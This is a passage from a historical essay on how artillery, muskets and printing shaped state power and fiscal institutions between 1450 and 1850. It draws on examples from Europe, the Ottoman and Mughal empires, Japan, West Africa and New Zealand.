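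This delay is a problem for a simple version of the theory. By 1600, cannon had been breaking walls for 150 years, and engineers had known how to defend against them for 75. Mangini and Petroff point out that the difference appears during the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648, the first conflict to threaten nearly every town in their sample. A town had no reason to surrender its independence until somebody was likely to attack it. But the timing is also consistent with states conquering territory for other reasons and then fortifying it. France often seized towns with outdated walls and modernised them, and under Louis XIV the engineer Vauban planned a system of fortresses along the new frontier. The map's last period runs from 1450 to 1800, so in most places it can't show whether conquest or fortification came first. It also omits Britain, western France and nearly all of Italy, where the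 new fortress originated.

Scott Abramson raised a broader objection in 2017. If war favoured large states, the small ones should have disappeared first, yet many survived for centuries, and he found that larger states were more likely to be conquered. He also found that the location of economic resources predicted the pattern of states better than war did. Mangini and Petroff reply that a rich city could buy its own fortress and stay independent, while a large state that couldn't move money from the interior to the border was vulnerable once an enemy had broken through.

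The reply is plausible, and Siena and Antwerp show that the price was a real constraint. But it explains both the survival of small states and the fall of large ones, so testing it requires an independent measure of which states could pay. David Stasavage's work gives another reason to doubt it. He found that self-governing cities could usually borrow on better terms than territorial states, and he attributes their decline to guilds that restricted trade. On his account, the cities had the money for walls but stopped growing. The evidence suggests that artillery put small states at a disadvantage but did not determine how many survived.

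### Drilled infantry and the military revolution

Rulers had to pay for infantry as well as walls. In 1494, armoured horsemen made up between half and two-thirds of the army that Charles VIII took to Italy. By the middle of the sixteenth century, foot soldiers outnumbered cavalry six to one in the French field army. A foot soldier cost less than a knight, but commanders needed many more foot soldiers, and these men had to be able to load, fire and hold a formation.

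Muskets were cheap compared with drill, as Adam Smith pointed out. During their revolt against Spain, Dutch commanders of the house of Nassau kept soldiers in garrisons and trained them continuously. Previously, a ruler could hire mercenaries for a campaign and dismiss them afterwards. But a drilled regiment lost its value if he dismissed it, so he had to pay it even in peacetime. After 1650, states increasingly supplied weapons from their own arsenals and paid officers regular salaries. Gennaioli and Voth report that European armies, excluding Russia and the Ottomans, grew from about 300,000 men in 1550 to more than a million in 1780. Wartime governments regularly spent 80% or more of their budgets on the military.

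Historians call these changes the military revolution, a term that Michael Roberts introduced in the 1950s. Geoffrey Parker later gave fortresses a central place in it. He argued that *trace italienne* fortresses needed larger garrisons, that besiegers needed still larger armies to surround them, and that rulers had to build stronger administrations to pay for both. His argument is one form of Charles Tilly's thesis that war made the state and the state made war.

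Parker's critics think armies grew mainly because populations and economies did, because American silver paid for soldiers, and because a few dynasties had large ambitions. The dates also weaken any theory that begins with guns. Flemish and Scottish foot soldiers defeated mounted knights at Courtrai in 1302 and Bannockburn in 1314, before cannon were useful, and rulers had begun to pay for permanent forces before guns mattered on the battlefield. Peifer therefore concludes that gunpowder accelerated the growth of the state but did not begin it.

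Nobles lost less power than the loss of their castles might suggest. Louis XIII of France reduced the number of private castles in the interior and built royal fortresses on the frontiers. In Spain, by contrast, the Duke of Medina-Sidonia still had enough weapons in the seventeenth century to equip a small army. Across Europe, nobles became the officers of the new armies, which is close to the arrangement Smith thought would keep a standing army loyal. A nobleman with a commission could still influence the king, but he now commanded troops that the king paid and could transfer to another commander.

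### When money began to win battles

If war had become a contest of budgets, richer states should have won more often. Gennaioli and Voth checked this by comparing the two sides' tax revenues in 374 battles between 1500 and 1800. Up to 1650, the richer side had no discernible advantage. After that, it won consistently more often, and by the end of the period its odds of success were 60 to 70% higher than its opponent's. In terms of the contest function, returns to spending appear to have risen.

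The result depends mostly on which side was richer. Gennaioli and Voth found no clear additional effect from how much richer it was in battles after 1650. Their data also cover battles, although this was an age of sieges, and a state might have been rich because it had been winning. Still, money became a good predictor of victory more than a century after the bastioned fortress appeared, at about the time that permanent, state-supplied armies became normal, so the drilled army may have mattered at least as much as the cannon.

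In their model, two rulers decide how much to invest in central tax collection, knowing that they may fight and that the winner will take the loser's future revenue. When money has little effect on who wins, war discourages this investment because the enemy may end up with the revenue, and poor rulers have a strong incentive to attack rich ones. When money matters a great deal, a ruler whose country is fairly united invests heavily and attacks weaker neighbours, while a ruler who faces strong local opposition finds the competition too expensive and drops out.

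Revenues did diverge in this way. The major European powers together collected 214 tons of silver a year in 1500 and about 4,400 tons in 1780. England's revenue rose 78-fold while Venice's only doubled. Poland's fell from half of England's to a twentieth, and its neighbours divided all its territory among themselves. Spain had the largest army in Europe in 1550 but taxed Castile heavily and its other kingdoms very little. When the Count-Duke of Olivares tried to make the others pay during the Thirty Years' War, Catalonia, Portugal and Naples rebelled.

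### Accountants in the Holy Roman Empire

The Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of territories in central Europe, offers a better test because many small states existed there side by side. *The Rise of Fiscal Capacity* (Cantoni, Mohr and Weigand, 2024) traces who ruled each of 2,382 towns in every year from 1400 to 1789. Its data cover 636 territories, including the hundreds that disappeared, which histories of successful states tend to leave out.

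Some rulers set up a chamber, a permanent office that kept central accounts of their income and spending. Previously, local officials had collected dues and spent much of the money on the spot, and rulers had often pawned towns to raise cash. The early chamber in Württemberg had only thirteen staff, including four scribes. It levied no new taxes, but it recorded what the ruler already owned, audited the local offices and stopped income from being lost.

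Only 39 territories adopted a chamber, starting with Württemberg in 1521. These territories became less likely to disappear through conquest or sale, and the risk of sale fell by about 84% of its average level. After a century, they had sole rule over 27% more towns than before. Their land also became more compact, which by the arithmetic above means fewer exposed towns for the same population. They pawned fewer towns, built more fortifications and arranged better marriages for their daughters. The chance that a dynasty would die out did not change, which is a useful check because bookkeeping shouldn't affect whether a ruler has a son.

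Cantoni and colleagues checked whether territories adopted chambers because they were already growing, and found no sign of faster growth beforehand. They also looked at pressure that came from outside the territories. The emperor levied taxes on the territories for his wars, mainly against the Ottomans, 30 times between 1522 and 1740. Each territory's share was fixed in advance, but the dates and total amounts depended on events elsewhere. Rulers passed the tax on to their subjects and could keep part of the money if they collected it efficiently. They were more likely to create chambers when the emperor's demands were high.

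These results concern the cost of war in general, since no Ottoman army reached the territories in the study. They also show that chambers had a fixed cost, which favoured large states, as the cost of a fortress did. More than half of the largest tenth of territories set up chambers, but most small ones never did because the benefit didn't justify the expense.

The chambers also changed the balance of power within the territories. The estates, which were assemblies of nobles, clergy and towns, had the right to refuse new taxes. But a chamber managed income that the ruler already controlled, so he didn't need their consent to create it or to spend what it saved. As chambers became the main institution of government, the estates gradually lost influence.

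### Who controlled the money

At the start of the sixteenth century, parliaments in most western European monarchies could refuse the extra taxes that a war required, but the king alone decided how to spend whatever he received. Parliaments had no right to audit him, so they had reason to grant little. This mattered less when vassals supplied soldiers directly, but it became a serious weakness once victory depended on cash.

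*Warfare, Fiscal Gridlock, and State Formation during Europe's Military Revolution* (Cox, Dincecco and Onorato 2025) argues that fiscal gridlock could end in two ways. The king could take away parliament's power to refuse taxes, or parliament could take away the king's power over spending. The study follows 101 territories in nine monarchies from 1500 to 1800, all of which divided these powers between king and parliament when they entered the study. It counts 193 major reforms aimed at parliaments' power over taxes, including failed attempts that provoked a major tax revolt, and 76 aimed at the crown's power over spending.

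By 1789, kings controlled both taxing and spending in more than half of the territories, and parliaments controlled both in about a tenth. The rest, fewer than 40%, still had the divided system. Most of these were on the edges of their monarchies, where local elites stood to gain less from the king's wars and had less to fear if he lost.

To find out whether war drove the change, Cox and colleagues recorded each monarchy's participation in major foreign wars and compared years within the same territory, allowing for events that affected all of Europe. If the monarch had been at war throughout the previous decade, the yearly chance of a reform against parliament's tax power was 3.6 percentage points higher than if he had not fought at all. If the chance in peacetime were zero, a yearly chance of 3.6% would add up to about 31% over ten years (1 − 0.964¹⁰).

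An ambitious king might both start wars and attack parliaments without the wars causing the attacks, so Cox and colleagues controlled for the ruling dynasty and for historians' ratings of each ruler's ability. The estimate stayed about the same. They also chose three wars at random and read the histories. In all three, the crown tried to gain more control over taxation to pay for the fighting. This is good evidence that war weakened parliaments. It is weaker evidence about the effect of cannon, because the method removes the effects of any change that reached all of Europe at once, including new technology.

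Kings won more often because a king could decide alone, had money and offices to give away, and could deal with his territories one at a time. The nobles and towns that wanted to keep their rights had to organise a common defence, and each could hope that others would take the risk.

Yet in western Europe, all but one of the absolutist monarchies in the study left a substantial part of spending to provincial parliaments or towns, because the monarchs needed loans quickly and lenders didn't trust them. In 1542, the emperor Charles V, who also ruled the Netherlands, let the provincial parliaments there collect a new tax on goods. The provinces sold annuities, which promised investors a regular income from the tax, and passed most of the proceeds to Charles. Investors bought them because their payments never went through his hands and courts could enforce a contract against the provinces. Other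 monarchs copied the arrangement. They could now impose taxes by decree, but they had given local bodies a lasting claim on part of the revenue.

The Ottoman Empire also fought long, expensive wars with many of the same weapons, and its armies and territory grew. But the sultan already controlled both taxing and spending, so there was no parliament that could gain or lose power to him through these wars.

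### England and the Netherlands

The parliamentary outcome was rare because monarchs saw losing control of spending as permanent and fought to prevent it. Cox and colleagues found only four lasting cases before 1800: the northern Netherlands, England, Ireland and Scotland. All four followed from the Dutch Revolt of the sixteenth century or the English revolution of 1688. War made the divided system hard to sustain, and the side that won by force controlled the money afterwards.

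Each group of rebels had advantages. The Dutch provinces had collected taxes and sold annuities for Charles V, so they already knew how to finance a war when they turned against his son. They also had modern fortifications, allies and land that was easy to flood. England had a single parliament for the whole kingdom, which made it harder for a king to overcome opponents one region at a time. The study counts 45 territories in the French monarchy and 37 in the Spanish, but only three in the English. Even so, the outcome in England was not certain. The Rump Parliament briefly controlled both taxes and spending after the civil war, but lost that control to Cromwell in 1653.

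Parliamentary control then proved an effective way to pay for war. Thomas Paine later called parliamentary government "the most productive machine for taxation ever invented". An absolute king could order a tax, but people could still evade it or revolt. When taxpayers' representatives decided how to use the money, they were more willing to grant it, and investors were more willing to lend. English revenue was unimpressive before 1688 and rose rapidly afterwards.

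So the costs of war gave some elites a stronger veto over their king, but they also made the state stronger against its rivals and better able to tax its subjects. Most subjects had no say in the bargain. In Ireland, for example, parliament gained control of public spending in 1695, but a new oath had barred Catholics, the great majority of the population, from sitting in it since 1691.

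## Handguns in Asia, Africa and the Pacific, 1500 to 1850

Muskets were cheap enough for many villages to buy, unlike siege artillery, which few towns could afford. A competent smith could copy a matchlock, which fires when a burning cord touches the powder, and European merchants sold muskets wherever people had something to trade. Between 1500 and 1850, Anatolian peasants, Indian landholders, Japanese villagers, West African traders and Māori war parties acquired them. If Orwell was right about cheap weapons, rulers in these places should have lost power to their subjects.

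### The gunpowder empires thesis

The best-known theory about guns in Asia explains how rulers gained power. Marshall Hodgson, in *The Venture of Islam* (1974), and later William McNeill described the Ottoman Empire, Safavid Persia and Mughal India as "gunpowder empires". A textbook chapter, *The Gunpowder Empires, 1300-1566*, summarises their argument. Around 1300 the Middle East was a patchwork of small principalities, but by the early sixteenth century two large empires dominated it. Their rulers centralised power, built bureaucracies that could raise large revenues and, most importantly, established regional monopolies over firearms. The theory is consistent with Orwell's rule, since it assumes that rulers kept the weapons to themselves.

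Critics think guns mattered less than this. D'souza (2002), in *Crisis before the Fall*, points out that cavalry was the core of all three armies. A skilled mounted archer could shoot more often and farther than a musketeer, while many large siege guns had a range of only 200 or 300 metres and could fire only once every half hour. Rulers paid most of their horsemen by letting them collect the taxes of a village or district. Conquests gave rulers more tax rights to grant, so D'souza argues that regular victories held the empires together, regardless of the weapons used.

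Gábor Ágoston, a historian of the Ottoman Empire, studied the famous Ottoman victories between 1453 and 1526 and concluded that firearms seldom decided them. The Ottomans usually had more men and better supplies, and at Mohács in 1526 both sides used guns extensively. Chiang's *Muskets Made the Ottoman State?* also cites Ágoston on a defeat in 1456, when an Ottoman army of 50,000 with excellent artillery failed to take Belgrade from 28,000 defenders, most of them badly equipped peasants. Most Janissaries, the sultan's permanent infantry, did not carry firearms until the second half of the sixteenth century, after the largest conquests.

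Persia fits the thesis better in one respect. Shah Abbas, who ruled from 1587 to 1629, wanted to depend less on the tribal cavalry that had brought his dynasty to power. He recruited Persian peasants as musketeers, gave muskets to a corps of royal slaves and cut the tribal cavalry from at least 60,000 men to about 30,000. To pay for the new troops, he took over land whose taxes had gone to tribal chiefs. Much as Philip II of Macedon had done with pikes, the shah armed and paid peasants and gained power at the chiefs' expense.

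### Ottoman musketeers

The Ottomans had a similar cavalry, the sipahis, each of whom lived on the taxes of a land grant called a timar. Many sipahis despised firearms. After 500 horsemen with muskets killed 2,500 of them, a report to an Ottoman commander included the complaint, "It was fire that routed us, not the enemy's valour". During the long war with the Habsburgs from 1593 to 1606, Ottoman commanders found that their mostly mounted troops faced an enemy made up mostly of infantry with muskets.

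By D'souza's figures, the number of sipahis fell from about 80,000 under Suleyman I in the mid-sixteenth century to 45,000 in 1609, and only about 8,000 held timars in 1630. The same figures put the Janissaries at 16,000 under Suleyman, 39,000 in 1609 and 53,000 in 1660. A recruit could learn to use a musket in months, whereas archery took years. He still needed drill, because even an experienced musketeer took about two minutes to reload. Börekçi (2006), in *A Contribution to the Military Revolution Debate*, found a description of Janissaries practising volley fire in 1605, with each rank shooting in turn while the others reloaded. The Janissaries used this technique at least as early as most western European armies, so a lack of skill does not explain what happened next.

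The Ottoman sultan owned the muskets and paid the soldiers, but he lost control over who joined. Janissary officers sold certificates of membership and brought in their own relatives. Many members went into business, and by the war of 1710–11 only 17% of the corps went on campaign. The Janissaries killed Osman II in 1622 when he tried to reform them, revolted over pay and blocked the adoption of the bayonet. They kept the power to block reforms until Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826. Muskets were only part of the cause, since the corps had begun to grow before the Habsburg war, partly to garrison new provinces. But the sultan needed trained infantry, which made it harder for him to refuse the Janissaries.

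The Ottoman sultan also hired peasants with muskets, known as sekban, for a single campaign at a time. Halil İnalcık, in an article of the 1970s on the spread of firearms in the Middle East, wrote that the men usually stayed together under their company captain after the campaign and looked for work with a provincial governor. If they found none, they took money and food from undefended villages. The government called them Celalis, its name for the rebels who overran much of Anatolia from the 1590s, and hired more sekban to pursue them. It also urged governors to recruit sekban. Governors extorted money from their provinces to pay these private armies, and some joined the rebellion after the sultan dismissed them for it.

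İnalcık's account explains why so many armed men were available, but not why they chose this life. Poor harvests, inflation and heavy wartime taxes all made farming less attractive. Not all the rebels were peasants. After the battle of Mezőkeresztes in 1596, the government took timars from cavalrymen who had missed the muster, and many of them turned to banditry too.

In *Bandits and Bureaucrats* (1994), the sociologist Karen Barkey argued that the leaders of these rebels wanted offices, pay and recognition within the state, and so did not threaten to bring it down. They had no programme for changing the government and did not try to lead the peasants, whom they robbed. The government could therefore win over some leaders and turn them against others. It offered the most famous early rebel, Karayazıcı, a district to govern, and in 1603 his brother Deli Hasan accepted the governorship of Bosnia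 and took his followers to fight the Habsburgs. The government killed many of the rebels it no longer needed, most ruthlessly between 1607 and 1610.

Ali Canbolad, who controlled Aleppo in 1606 and 1607, fits Barkey's argument less well, because he made a treaty with the Grand Duke of Tuscany and seems to have wanted a state of his own. The sultan's army defeated him within two years. Barkey's interpretation otherwise fits the sekban's circumstances, since a musketeer whose only trade was fighting needed an employer, and the sultan was the richest one available.

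The sultans tried to restrict access to firearms. They made gunpowder manufacture a state monopoly, put villages with deposits of saltpetre (the main ingredient of gunpowder) under treasury supervision, and repeatedly ordered officials to confiscate peasants' muskets. But they could hardly disarm the countryside while hiring musketeers from it every few years. Many villagers fled. Captains and governors benefited, as did the provincial notables who later took over tax collection.

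### Muskets in the Mughal countryside

The Mughal emperors also tried to keep handguns under central control. In 1528 Babur, the founder of the dynasty, took back a third of his nobles' revenue to pay for firearms and musketeers. According to Rezavi, in *The Decline of Mughal Empire*, nobles did not have to maintain their own musketeers. One imperial order let holders of revenue grants use the government's musketeers only if they paid a tax on each measure of land. City police chiefs had instructions to restrict blacksmiths.

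Iqtidar Alam Khan, a historian at Aligarh, argues that these controls failed, which weakened the empire. In the late sixteenth century, a handgun cost between half a rupee and 9 rupees, while a bow cost between a quarter of a rupee and 18 rupees. Khan's sources describe how, by the seventeenth century, peasants ploughed with a gun stuck in the ground beside them and nobles were killed in gunfights. A religious biography from the 1640s says that villagers had once been cowardly and stupid but now carried guns everywhere. Armed villagers and zamindars, local landholders with a hereditary claim to part of the harvest, could resist the cavalry that enforced the land tax.

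This is the Asian case closest to Orwell's prediction. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, though, and no one has a count of muskets that would show how quickly they spread. The countryside was also already armed under Akbar, when the empire was growing. Rezavi gives a total of nearly 4 million foot soldiers under local authorities, based on a survey from Akbar's reign. Most of them had no firearms. Their number alone did not stop Akbar from taxing them, so if Khan is right, muskets must have made each man considerably more dangerous.

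Other historians emphasize taxes. Irfan Habib argued in *The Agrarian System of Mughal India* (1963) that the emperor moved his revenue-holders so often that none had reason to care whether the peasants could pay in future years. In his account, they took too much, and the peasants fled or followed a zamindar into revolt. Another explanation is that the emperors ran short of revenue to grant to their nobles. John Richards disputed this. He found that the conquered south had land to distribute, but that Aurangzeb, who ruled until 1707, distributed it badly.

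D'souza places more weight on the war in the south. The Marathas, whom Aurangzeb never subdued, avoided open battle and used light cavalry to raid his supply lines. The war became ruinously expensive, and nobles lost confidence that the emperor would win. His most damaging enemies relied on speed more than firepower, which counts against the musket as the main cause. Khan's theory works better for explaining why revolts elsewhere were expensive to suppress. Habib's explains why people rebelled, and the two are easy to combine.

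Regional rulers, rather than peasants, ended up with the power that the emperor lost. Jat farmers near Agra, for instance, rebelled in 1669 under a zamindar. His successors fortified the area, and by the middle of the eighteenth century they ruled it as the kingdom of Bharatpur and collected their own taxes. In Bengal, Awadh and Hyderabad, the emperor's governors kept the revenue and founded dynasties. D'souza notes that such successor states taxed more efficiently than the Mughals had and worked more closely with local magnates. Farmers in these states may have found their new rulers harder to evade than the Mughals.

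### Unification and village guns in Japan

Japan in the mid-sixteenth century had no effective central government, and regional lords had been at war for decades. In 1543 a storm brought Portuguese traders to the island of Tanegashima. Its lord bought two of their matchlocks and ordered a local swordsmith to copy them, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT). Japan had many skilled metalworkers, and within a generation its armies were using guns in large numbers.

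Access to guns in Japan was broad at first. Leagues of villagers, townspeople and Buddhist monks bought and made them, and some of the country's best gunners came from the Saika league in Kii province. With their help, the fortified temple of Honganji at Osaka held out for ten years against Oda Nobunaga, the warlord who began unifying Japan, before surrendering in 1580. Nobunaga's successor, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, conquered Kii in 1585 and brought the rest of the country under his authority by 1590.

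Nobunaga's most famous victory with guns came at Nagashino in 1575. In Geoffrey Parker's account, 3,000 gunners stood in three ranks and fired in turn. Historians have since questioned the number and the rotating volleys, which come from a later chronicle. The warlords who won were better able than the leagues to feed large armies, hold the towns where gunsmiths worked and keep infantry in order. In *Guns and Government*, Morillo compares Japan with Europe to see whether guns caused the growth of armies and states. Guns reached Japan late, in 1543, and spread quickly, so changes already under way before then must have had other causes. He concludes that stronger government made effective infantry possible, with or without guns.

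In 1588 Hideyoshi issued his "sword hunt" order to disarm villagers. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) explains why Japanese historians reject the story that the order succeeded and the Japanese abandoned firearms for more than 200 years. Noel Perrin, a professor of English, made that story famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), and campaigners on both sides of the American gun control debate still repeat it.

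The first article of the order banned villagers from having swords, bows, spears and guns, but the second mentioned only swords and short swords, and officials mostly enforced the ban only on those. They wanted to show who was a samurai, so they cared more about who wore a sword in public than about who kept a gun at home. Villagers needed guns to protect crops from boar and deer. In the Kumamoto domain, villagers in the main districts had 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. Villagers in the Matsumoto domain had over 1,000 in 1687, while its samurai had 200. Some estimates on the Samurai Archives wiki put the national total at 150,000 to 200,000 under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868.

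Villagers used these guns effectively in 1637, when about 14,000 of them rebelled in the Shimabara and Karatsu domains. Many were practised hunters, and the government needed some 120,000 men and several months to defeat them. It killed nearly all the rebels. The lord of Karatsu then confiscated 324 guns from the survivors in his territory, but his replacement returned them in 1639. The new lord evidently thought that boar damaging crops were a bigger problem than armed villagers, or that he could manage the risk in other ways.

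An ordinance of 1610 threatened to kill everyone in a village that used bows, spears or guns in a dispute over land or water. Domains registered each gun and treated it as their property, while the village decided who could use it. One village refused to renew a man's permission because it considered him selfish, and gave his gun to someone it trusted. Villagers had access to guns, but they had accepted an arrangement in which neighbours watched each other on behalf of the lord.

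Enomoto describes an informal agreement between lords and villagers not to use guns against each other. Villagers protesting against taxes brought guns to make signals, and by the mid-eighteenth century the shogunate generally prohibited lords from firing on protesters unless the protesters fired first. She attributes the lords' restraint mainly to their need to seem legitimate, although the memory of the 1637 rebellion may have helped. The restraint gave villagers some room to negotiate over taxes but no part in choosing who governed them.

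Comparing Japan with the Ottoman Empire suggests why it is so difficult to disarm people once guns have spread. Both governments faced a countryside full of guns. The shoguns fought almost no wars between 1638 and the 1850s, so they had no need to hire village musketeers, and villagers who could rely on their domain for protection had less reason to fight. The shoguns also left most of the guns in the countryside. By the nineteenth century, more people had lost their land, some had become armed outlaws, and the system of village control was beginning to fail.

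### Guns and captives in West Africa

There is no evidence that West Africans made firearms in the eighteenth century, although their blacksmiths repaired them. They depended on European traders for guns, and what the traders most wanted in exchange was captives. Matchlocks had worked badly in the tropics, but the more reliable flintlock, which makes its own spark, spread from the 1680s. The trade in captives grew quickly at about the same time. England's Royal African Company shipped about 2,600 firearms a year in the early 1680s. Estimates for all European traders in the late eighteenth century range from 200,000 to 400,000 a year.

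Historians have long argued about whether the guns caused the enslavement. Some argue that a community without guns could not defend itself, and could buy them only by capturing and selling its neighbours. Sceptics such as John Thornton reply that African rulers fought for their own political reasons and sold the prisoners afterwards. Osei Bonsu, king of Asante, told a British visitor in the early nineteenth century, "I cannot make war to catch slaves in the Bush, like a thief".

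Whatley (2017), in *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade*, tested the link with annual figures from 1699 to 1807. British customs records do not list guns separately, so he used gunpowder, which spoils quickly in a humid climate and therefore roughly indicates how much firepower was available each year. He also used the number of captives taken aboard British ships and the value of the goods that paid for them.

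All three series grew over the century, so a simple correlation between powder and captives (0.80 in logarithms) proves little. Whatley first estimated the long-run relationship between them. He then looked at what happened in the year after gunpowder imports rose above the level this relationship predicted. The delay matters because capturing people and marching them to the coast takes time. If powder and captives had moved together only within the same year, the reason might simply have been that sellers liked to be paid in powder.

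To allow for powder that helped capture people whom French or Portuguese traders then bought, he also gave British gunpowder more weight in years when Britain dominated the ports where it bought most of its captives. With this weighting, for every 10% by which gunpowder exceeded its long-run level, exports of captives rose by about 1.5% the next year. If there were no effect, a result this strong would occur by chance about 5% of the time. Without the weighting, the estimate is 1.2% and too imprecise to rule out zero. Extra exports of captives in turn attracted more gunpowder for another two or three years.

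Whatley's results imply that a 10% increase in gunpowder raised exports of captives by an average of about 5% over five years. He writes that a 1% increase raised exports by 50%, but his model uses logarithms, so the figure makes sense only as about 0.5%. The effect is still large, because British powder shipments multiplied during the century.

He made two further checks, and both leave some doubt. He first replaced gunpowder with 17 other kinds of goods that should have had no effect on the capture of people. Four appeared to have an effect, though chance would probably produce only one or two such results. One of the four, wrought iron, may have included guns, but the others were glass, miscellaneous manufactures and a class of textiles. He also looked for changes in gunpowder supply that had nothing to do with Africa. When a European war ended, British powder mills had spare capacity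 and sold powder more cheaply to slave traders. Using this spare capacity to predict gunpowder shipments gave a slightly larger estimate, 1.8 to 1.9%, but the prediction was weak. Peace also made the Atlantic safer for slave ships, so it could have raised the number of captives even if gunpowder had no effect.

His 2014 draft, *The Gun-Slave Cycle in the 18th Century British Slave Trade*, found the cycle only in the first half of the century, so the result depends somewhat on how he set up the model. The combined evidence makes it likely that gunpowder increased enslavement, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

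Regional histories show who gained power, which the national totals can't. On the Gold Coast, several Akan groups formed the Asante confederation to protect themselves from a stronger neighbour, Denkyira. They defeated Denkyira in 1701, after obtaining guns and cutting off its supply of them. By 1750 Asante claimed most of what is now Ghana, and it kept its northern territories weak by stopping weapons from reaching them. Further east, Dahomey built a standing army with muskets and dominated its region by 1730. Almost anyone could use a gun, but these new states gained power because they controlled the roads along which guns travelled.

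In the hinterland of the Bight of Biafra, in present-day Nigeria, merchants gained power. The Aro, a trading network with access to guns and armed allies, expanded by force into the densely populated Igbo country from about 1740. David Northrup doubts that guns contributed much to this expansion, since the region had no large state armies and ordinary people used most of the imported guns for hunting, self-defence and funeral salutes. If he is right, access to guns was unusually broad there. Yet Bonny, the region's main port, exported rapidly growing numbers of captives, so guns in many households did not protect the people whom kidnappers took.

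To protect themselves, some villages without a state built walls or moved to rough country, and others paid tribute, sometimes in captives. On the coast of Guinea-Bissau, people sold captives for iron to forge their own weapons. A gun made its owner safer, but each community that traded captives for guns gave its neighbours a stronger reason to do the same.

### The Musket Wars in New Zealand

Māori, who lived in independent tribes, went through a similar arms race in about thirty years. The first muskets they bought from European ships did not help much. At Moremonui in 1807 or 1808, Ngāti Whātua fighters with traditional weapons ambushed and defeated a Ngāpuhi war party from the far north that had a few muskets.

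In northern New Zealand, the Ngāpuhi leader Hongi Hika spent years collecting muskets. He visited England in 1820 and was given many presents, most of which he traded for muskets in Sydney on the way home. He returned in 1821 with several hundred. Over the next few years he attacked tribes further south who had almost none, and killed or captured thousands of people. Captives grew potatoes and prepared flax, which Ngāpuhi sold to European ships for more muskets. Other tribes then had to find goods to sell, and some raided their own neighbours for labour. Historians often put the deaths in these wars between 1807 and 1845 at about 20,000, perhaps a fifth of the Māori population, but nobody counted at the time.

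As in West Africa, historians disagree about how much the guns caused. Angela Ballara argued in *Taua* (2003) that Māori fought these wars over insults, killings and other grievances that custom required them to avenge, and that they had fought large battles before they had muskets. James Belich, in *Making Peoples* (1996), emphasised the potato, which fed war parties on much longer expeditions. Muskets could still have had an effect if both are right, because they help to explain why Hongi so easily defeated the people he attacked over old grievances.

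Hongi's advantage did not last. By the early 1830s most tribes had muskets and had rebuilt their fortified villages with trenches and firing positions, so attackers could no longer expect an easy victory. This, along with exhaustion and the spread of Christianity, reduced the fighting. Hongi, who died of a gunshot wound in 1828, had won battles across much of the North Island, but he usually went home afterwards and had no officials to tax the people he defeated.

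No state like Asante emerged in New Zealand, and geography is probably one reason. European ships could trade at dozens of harbours, so no tribe could cut off the others' supply of guns. Once the tribes had nearly equal access to guns, they could again deter each other, although by then many had lost their land or most of their people.

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, 800 kilometres to the east, never had access to guns. About 900 Māori from two displaced tribes arrived there in 1835 with muskets. The Moriori, who numbered around 1,600 and had a long-standing law against killing, met and decided not to fight. The newcomers killed about 300 of them and enslaved the rest.

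## Printing, 1450 to 1800

Around 1450, Johannes Gutenberg and his partners in Mainz began to print books with movable metal type. People who expect open technology to disperse power cite the printing press alongside the musket because it let critics reach thousands of strangers, even though it gave them no military force. The press helped break the Catholic Church's religious monopoly in western Europe, but in many of the places that left the Church, a king, prince or city council took over much of its property and authority.

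### The cost of printing

The price of books fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, according to Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011). Most of the saving came from making many copies at once. Dittmar and Seabold's *New Media and Market Structure* (2017) gives an example from 1483, when the Ripoli press in Italy paid 3 florins for every 20 pages of Plato it set in type and then printed almost 1,000 copies. A good scribe charged 1 florin to copy 20 pages once. Typesetting was therefore cheaper than hand copying for a run of four or more, and over the full run it added almost nothing to the cost of each book, although the printer still had to pay for paper and labour.

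By 1500, printers had set up presses in 205 of about 1,800 European towns and cities. Guilds did not control the trade in most places, and governments at first did little to regulate it, so anyone with enough capital could enter. The capital requirement ruled out most people. In the mid-sixteenth century, a full set of equipment cost four to ten years of a skilled worker's wages. The method of casting type also remained partly secret until an Italian metalworking manual explained it in 1540. Nearly 40% of the cities with printing had only one firm.

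Access to print was therefore much broader for readers than for publishers. Unlike a musket, which a farmer could buy and fire himself, a pamphlet gave him no means of replying in print. Most people could not even read. The historian Euan Cameron estimated that 5 to 10% of people could read in most German towns of the 1520s and perhaps 30% in the most sophisticated ones, so most of the audience heard printed texts read aloud in inns, workshops and markets.

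Pettegree writes in *Print and the Reformation* that most early printers went bankrupt because they printed too many copies of the same Latin books. The survivors moved to the big commercial cities and relied on orders from the Church and the state. Their favourite job was printing indulgence certificates, which the Church gave to donors as a remission of punishment for their sins. Each certificate filled one side of a sheet, and a single customer would order thousands and pay in cash.

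### Agent of change or agent of power

Elizabeth Eisenstein made the best-known case for print as a liberating force in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). She argued that printing preserved texts in many identical copies, so scholars far apart could compare and correct them, and authorities could no longer suppress a radical idea by destroying a few manuscripts. Cheap books also encouraged more people to learn to read and let them consult sources their priests had not chosen.

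Lamal, Cumby and Helmers (2021) argue in *Print and Power in Early Modern Europe (1500–1800)* that established authorities used the press at least as much as their opponents did. They think historians overlooked this because of what libraries chose to keep. Collectors saved striking books and pamphlets, but few copies survive of the ordinances, forms and notices that made up much of a printer's daily work, and most of those are in government archives. This bias is the opposite of the one that hides failed revolts, because here the dissenters left the better record.

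Archives can also reveal who paid for a pamphlet. In 1688, as William of Orange prepared to invade England, the Dutch authorities banned a pamphlet that slandered the English king. William was behind both. The ban hid his involvement and attracted more readers. Anyone who found only the pamphlet in a library might take it for popular dissent.

Eisenstein's critics are probably right about what printers produced most often, but the quantity of official printing doesn't show who gained power from the press, because one pamphlet may have changed more than ten thousand tax forms did. The Reformation is the best case to examine, because it was the first mass movement to use the press and it changed who governed a large part of Europe.

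### How Luther reached his readers

In October 1517, Martin Luther, a friar and professor in the small town of Wittenberg, wrote ninety-five theses in Latin against the sale of indulgences. Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking "Distance From"*, uses a catalogue of early printed books to trace how his writings spread. Within about two months, printers had issued them in five cities, including Basel at the far end of the Holy Roman Empire. By January 1518, theologians in Rome were examining the theses.

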